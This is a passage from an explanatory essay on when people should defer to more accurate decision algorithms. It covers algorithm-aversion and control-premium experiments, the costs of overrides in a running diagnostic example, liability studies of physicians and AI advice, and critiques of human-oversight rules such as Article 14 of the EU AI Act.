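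In a second study, the researchers varied the size of the permitted adjustment. When participants couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. That rose to 71% when they could change the forecasts by 10 percentiles, and 68% when they could change them by only 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5, so expecting to correct the model was probably not why people chose it. Participants who could adjust the forecasts were still more accurate, because more of them used the model. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people want to be an author of the result, which even a tiny adjustment allows. The preference may not be specific to machines, since participants were also more willing to use another person's forecasts if they could modify them.

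A physician can't adjust a yes-or-no diagnosis by 2 percentiles, but a hospital could limit the number of overrides. If physicians could override the machine in at most 5 of every 100 cases, the hospital would still get 85 cases right even if every override were wrong, compared with 70 if physicians decided everything. We don't know whether physicians would be satisfied with so few overrides, although in one condition of the first study, 73% of people chose the model when they could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts.

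Economists have tried to measure how much people will pay for control itself. In *The Control Premium*, a 2012 working paper by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, participants chose between a bet that paid $20 if they answered a quiz question correctly and one that paid $20 if a partner answered a different question correctly. They had already estimated the chance of each correct answer, and they saw these estimates when they chose. Anyone who bet on themselves despite giving their partner the better chance was knowingly giving up expected earnings.

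In the published version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) calculate that participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices if they had cared only about money, given their own estimates. They actually did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control, or $0.62 to $1.19 according to the working paper. This premium varied widely among participants. The most common premium was zero, and some people preferred not to have control. Giving participants more information about their partners hardly changed the premium, so ambiguity aversion doesn't seem to explain it.

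Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz reached a similar figure in 2014 by another method. Participants stated the minimum effort a partner would have to make before they would delegate a decision. At that minimum, they should have found deciding and delegating equally good. The researchers then presented the two options as plain lotteries, with the same chances of winning but no decision attached, and asked participants what each was worth to them. Participants valued the lottery that matched delegating about 17% more on average, so they had evidently been giving up that much for the right to decide. In a large online sample, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) also found that people value making their own choices for its own sake, with large differences between individuals.

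These amounts are too small to explain the choice in the running example. A person who would give up 8% to 15% of their expected successes to keep control should refuse a machine that is right 90% of the time only if they themselves are right at least 77% to 83% of the time. The human is right only 70% of the time, so someone with an average taste for control who still chose the human would have to be overestimating the human or have some other reason. The comparison is rough because the experiments involved small sums and human partners, not machines.

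The participants also paid for control out of their own earnings. A patient who insists on a human diagnosis makes a similar choice, and there is a good case for respecting it if the patient knows the error rates. It is much harder to defend a physician who risks a patient's health by keeping control for the satisfaction of deciding.

### Woods on bias against machines

The law professor Andrew Woods argues in *Robophobia* (2022) that scholars worry a lot about machines' bias against people but very little about people's bias against machines. His concern is harm to people rather than fairness to machines. He argues that people tolerate far more risk from one another than from machines, on the roads and in hospitals, courts and the military, and that other people are injured or treated unjustly as a result. For example, he thinks it would be a mistake to reject self-driving cars because of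 a single fatal accident if human drivers kill more people.

This argument is good when the machine's record is strong and rare disasters are a small part of the risk. Out of every 1,000 people, the human misjudges 200 whom the machine would have judged correctly, and those people are just as badly off as if a machine had misjudged them.

Some of the different treatment is justified, though. Every copy of a program shares its faults, so it can be sensible to suspend a program after an unexplained failure but keep a physician at work after a similar one. But at 20 cases a day, suspending the program leads to 4 extra errors a day, or about 120 a month. Woods's argument applies fully to a hospital that suspends a program after one shocking error and never calculates how many extra errors the suspension causes.

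### What else a human decision provides

People also defend human decisions on grounds other than accuracy, most commonly that somebody must answer for the outcome. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis may want an explanation, an apology or compensation, and a program can't be ashamed or lose its licence. But a person or organisation can answer for a decision without having made it. A hospital can accept legal responsibility for a program it has chosen, name an official who must explain its failures, and compensate the patients. Similarly, the tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible for its chatbot.

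Putting a physician in charge just to have someone to blame can make accountability worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. So the need for accountability doesn't justify accepting 200 extra errors.

The right to be heard is harder to satisfy without a human decision-maker. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people's willingness to accept decisions by courts and the police depends heavily on whether they feel they received a fair hearing, even when the result goes against them. For a benefit claim with clear rules, it might be enough for a person to listen, record any new facts and give them to the machine. This would be a poor substitute for a sentencing hearing, where defendants want to persuade someone who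 can understand remorse and has the power to show mercy.

A hearing before a human judge can therefore justify some additional errors, depending on who suffers from them. A defendant might reasonably accept a greater risk of wrongful detention in exchange for a human hearing, but can't accept a greater risk of violence on behalf of a future victim. This reason for preferring human control hardly applies in an emergency department, where a patient with chest pain has little use for a hearing about the ECG.

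Being able to contest a decision is valuable partly because it reduces errors. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year, which gave wrong results for those with irregular earnings. It then left recipients to disprove the debts. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$720 million for some 470,000 debts. Easier appeals might have revealed the problem much earlier. The scheme was not an expert machine, however, since nobody had shown that its calculations were accurate.

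Even if a machine makes the original decision, a person can still review the case when someone appeals. However, if everyone appealed and reviewers who are right 70% of the time replaced the machine's decisions with their own, accuracy would fall back to 70%. Reviewers should change a decision only if the appeal brings new facts or reveals a mistake in the data. Appeals are also of little use when a decision is urgent and irreversible. For example, an appeal can't help a patient whose heart muscle has already died.

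Finally, physicians who no longer make diagnoses may lose the skill, as the evidence from colonoscopy suggests. If the machine is unavailable in 1% of cases and regular practice keeps physicians at 70% accuracy instead of 60%, their practice prevents 1 error per 1,000 cases, far too few to justify 200 errors. The benefit would be greater if the machine might fail for months, or if skilled physicians also caught some of its worst errors.

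Physicians can also practise without making the final decision. A hospital could have them read some tracings before they see the machine's answer. The hospital would then act on the machine's answer and later tell the physicians whether their own reading or the machine's was right. This takes time but adds no errors. Even if physicians decided 5% of cases alone, the hospital would make only 10 extra errors per 1,000.

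### When the chooser doesn't bear the errors

A misdiagnosis harms the patient, but the physician may be sued for it, so a physician's decision whether to follow an AI system can depend on which mistakes juries punish. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to imagine being jurors in a case in which a treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

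Participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting non-standard advice gave physicians no similar protection. The fear that juries will punish doctors for following a machine's advice therefore seems exaggerated. But a physician who wants to avoid liability has most reason to follow the advice when it matches standard care, which is also when it makes the least difference.

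In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge cases of missed diagnosis. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain and the patient sued. About 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI program had detected the bleeding, compared with 50% if the program had missed it too. Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist for disagreeing with the program if they learned how often its alarms were false.

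Both studies used short written cases and the jurors did not deliberate, so real verdicts may differ. But if juries do react this way, radiologists have a strong reason to act on every alarm, since a false alarm is much less likely to lead to a trial than a missed bleed. They also have little reason to drop their own suspicion when the machine finds nothing. Radiologists who followed both incentives would act whenever either they or the machine found something. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with chest pain, that rule produced about 350 false alarms, compared with 95 for the machine alone.

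Suppose instead that a physician could be sued as easily for wrongly following the machine as for wrongly overriding it. In the running example, when the two disagree, the machine is right 27 times for every 7 times the human is. A physician who cared only about avoiding liability would still follow the machine unless the penalty for wrongly following it was nearly four times the penalty for wrongly overriding it. If the human were right in 88 cases overall instead of 70, a penalty only about 1.2 times as large would be enough to make the physician override the machine. Liability rules are therefore most likely to distort decisions when the human and the machine are almost equally good.

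In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau expect liability to push hospitals too far towards machines. Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with accepted professional practice, so once machines are clearly better at a type of diagnosis, courts may come to treat failing to use one as negligent. Hospitals would then have little legal reason to pay for a human diagnosis as well, and dropping it would save staff costs.

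They worry that if fewer physicians made diagnoses, developers would have less independent material for improving medical programs, which are trained partly on those diagnoses, and fewer people would be able to notice that a program had gone wrong. They therefore want the law to require meaningful human participation. This concern is weaker when a later test reveals the truth, as an image of the artery does for a suspected blockage, than when only an expert's opinion can confirm the condition. Even then, the law could require hospitals to collect independent human diagnoses for a sample of patients without letting those diagnoses determine every treatment.

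### Rules that require human oversight

Many governments want a person to be able to intervene when a machine makes or recommends an important decision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, such as many that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

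In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that most people can't do what the policies expect of them. People often follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and telling them about automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Green also thinks the policies do harm by making a flawed system look safe. An agency can buy a program that should never have been used, assign an official to oversee it, and blame the official when the program fails.

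The evidence on overrides by judges and managers supports much of his first argument. In the earlier example, physicians who overrode the machine whenever they felt certain corrected 6 errors and caused 9 in every 100 cases. A law that guaranteed them that power would add 30 errors per 1,000 cases. This is far fewer than the 200 that come with full human control, but people usually support such rules because they expect them to reduce errors.

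In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that a human may be there to correct errors, but also to protect people's dignity, explain a decision, take responsibility or slow a process down. A person who is bad at catching errors may still be good at explaining a refusal to an applicant, so lawmakers should specify which job they want the human to do. This answers Green only where the human's job isn't to improve accuracy. It would be misleading to present someone whose role is to listen sympathetically as a safeguard against wrong diagnoses.

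Another reply is that oversight fails mainly when institutions organise it badly. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers need enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own behaviour, and intentions that suit the role. A physician with two minutes per case and no information beyond the tracing would lack at least access to the relevant facts. Article 14 covers some of these conditions by addressing whether overseers understand the system and can stop it. But good design can't give overseers skills that people lack, such as recognising a confident error that looks exactly like a correct answer.

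Green does not want algorithms to run without people. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and he would have the public review both before the agency goes ahead. Article 14 requires developers to make oversight possible but does not itself require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. A hospital could measure this by giving its physicians old cases with known outcomes, including some that the machine got wrong, and counting the errors they correct and introduce.
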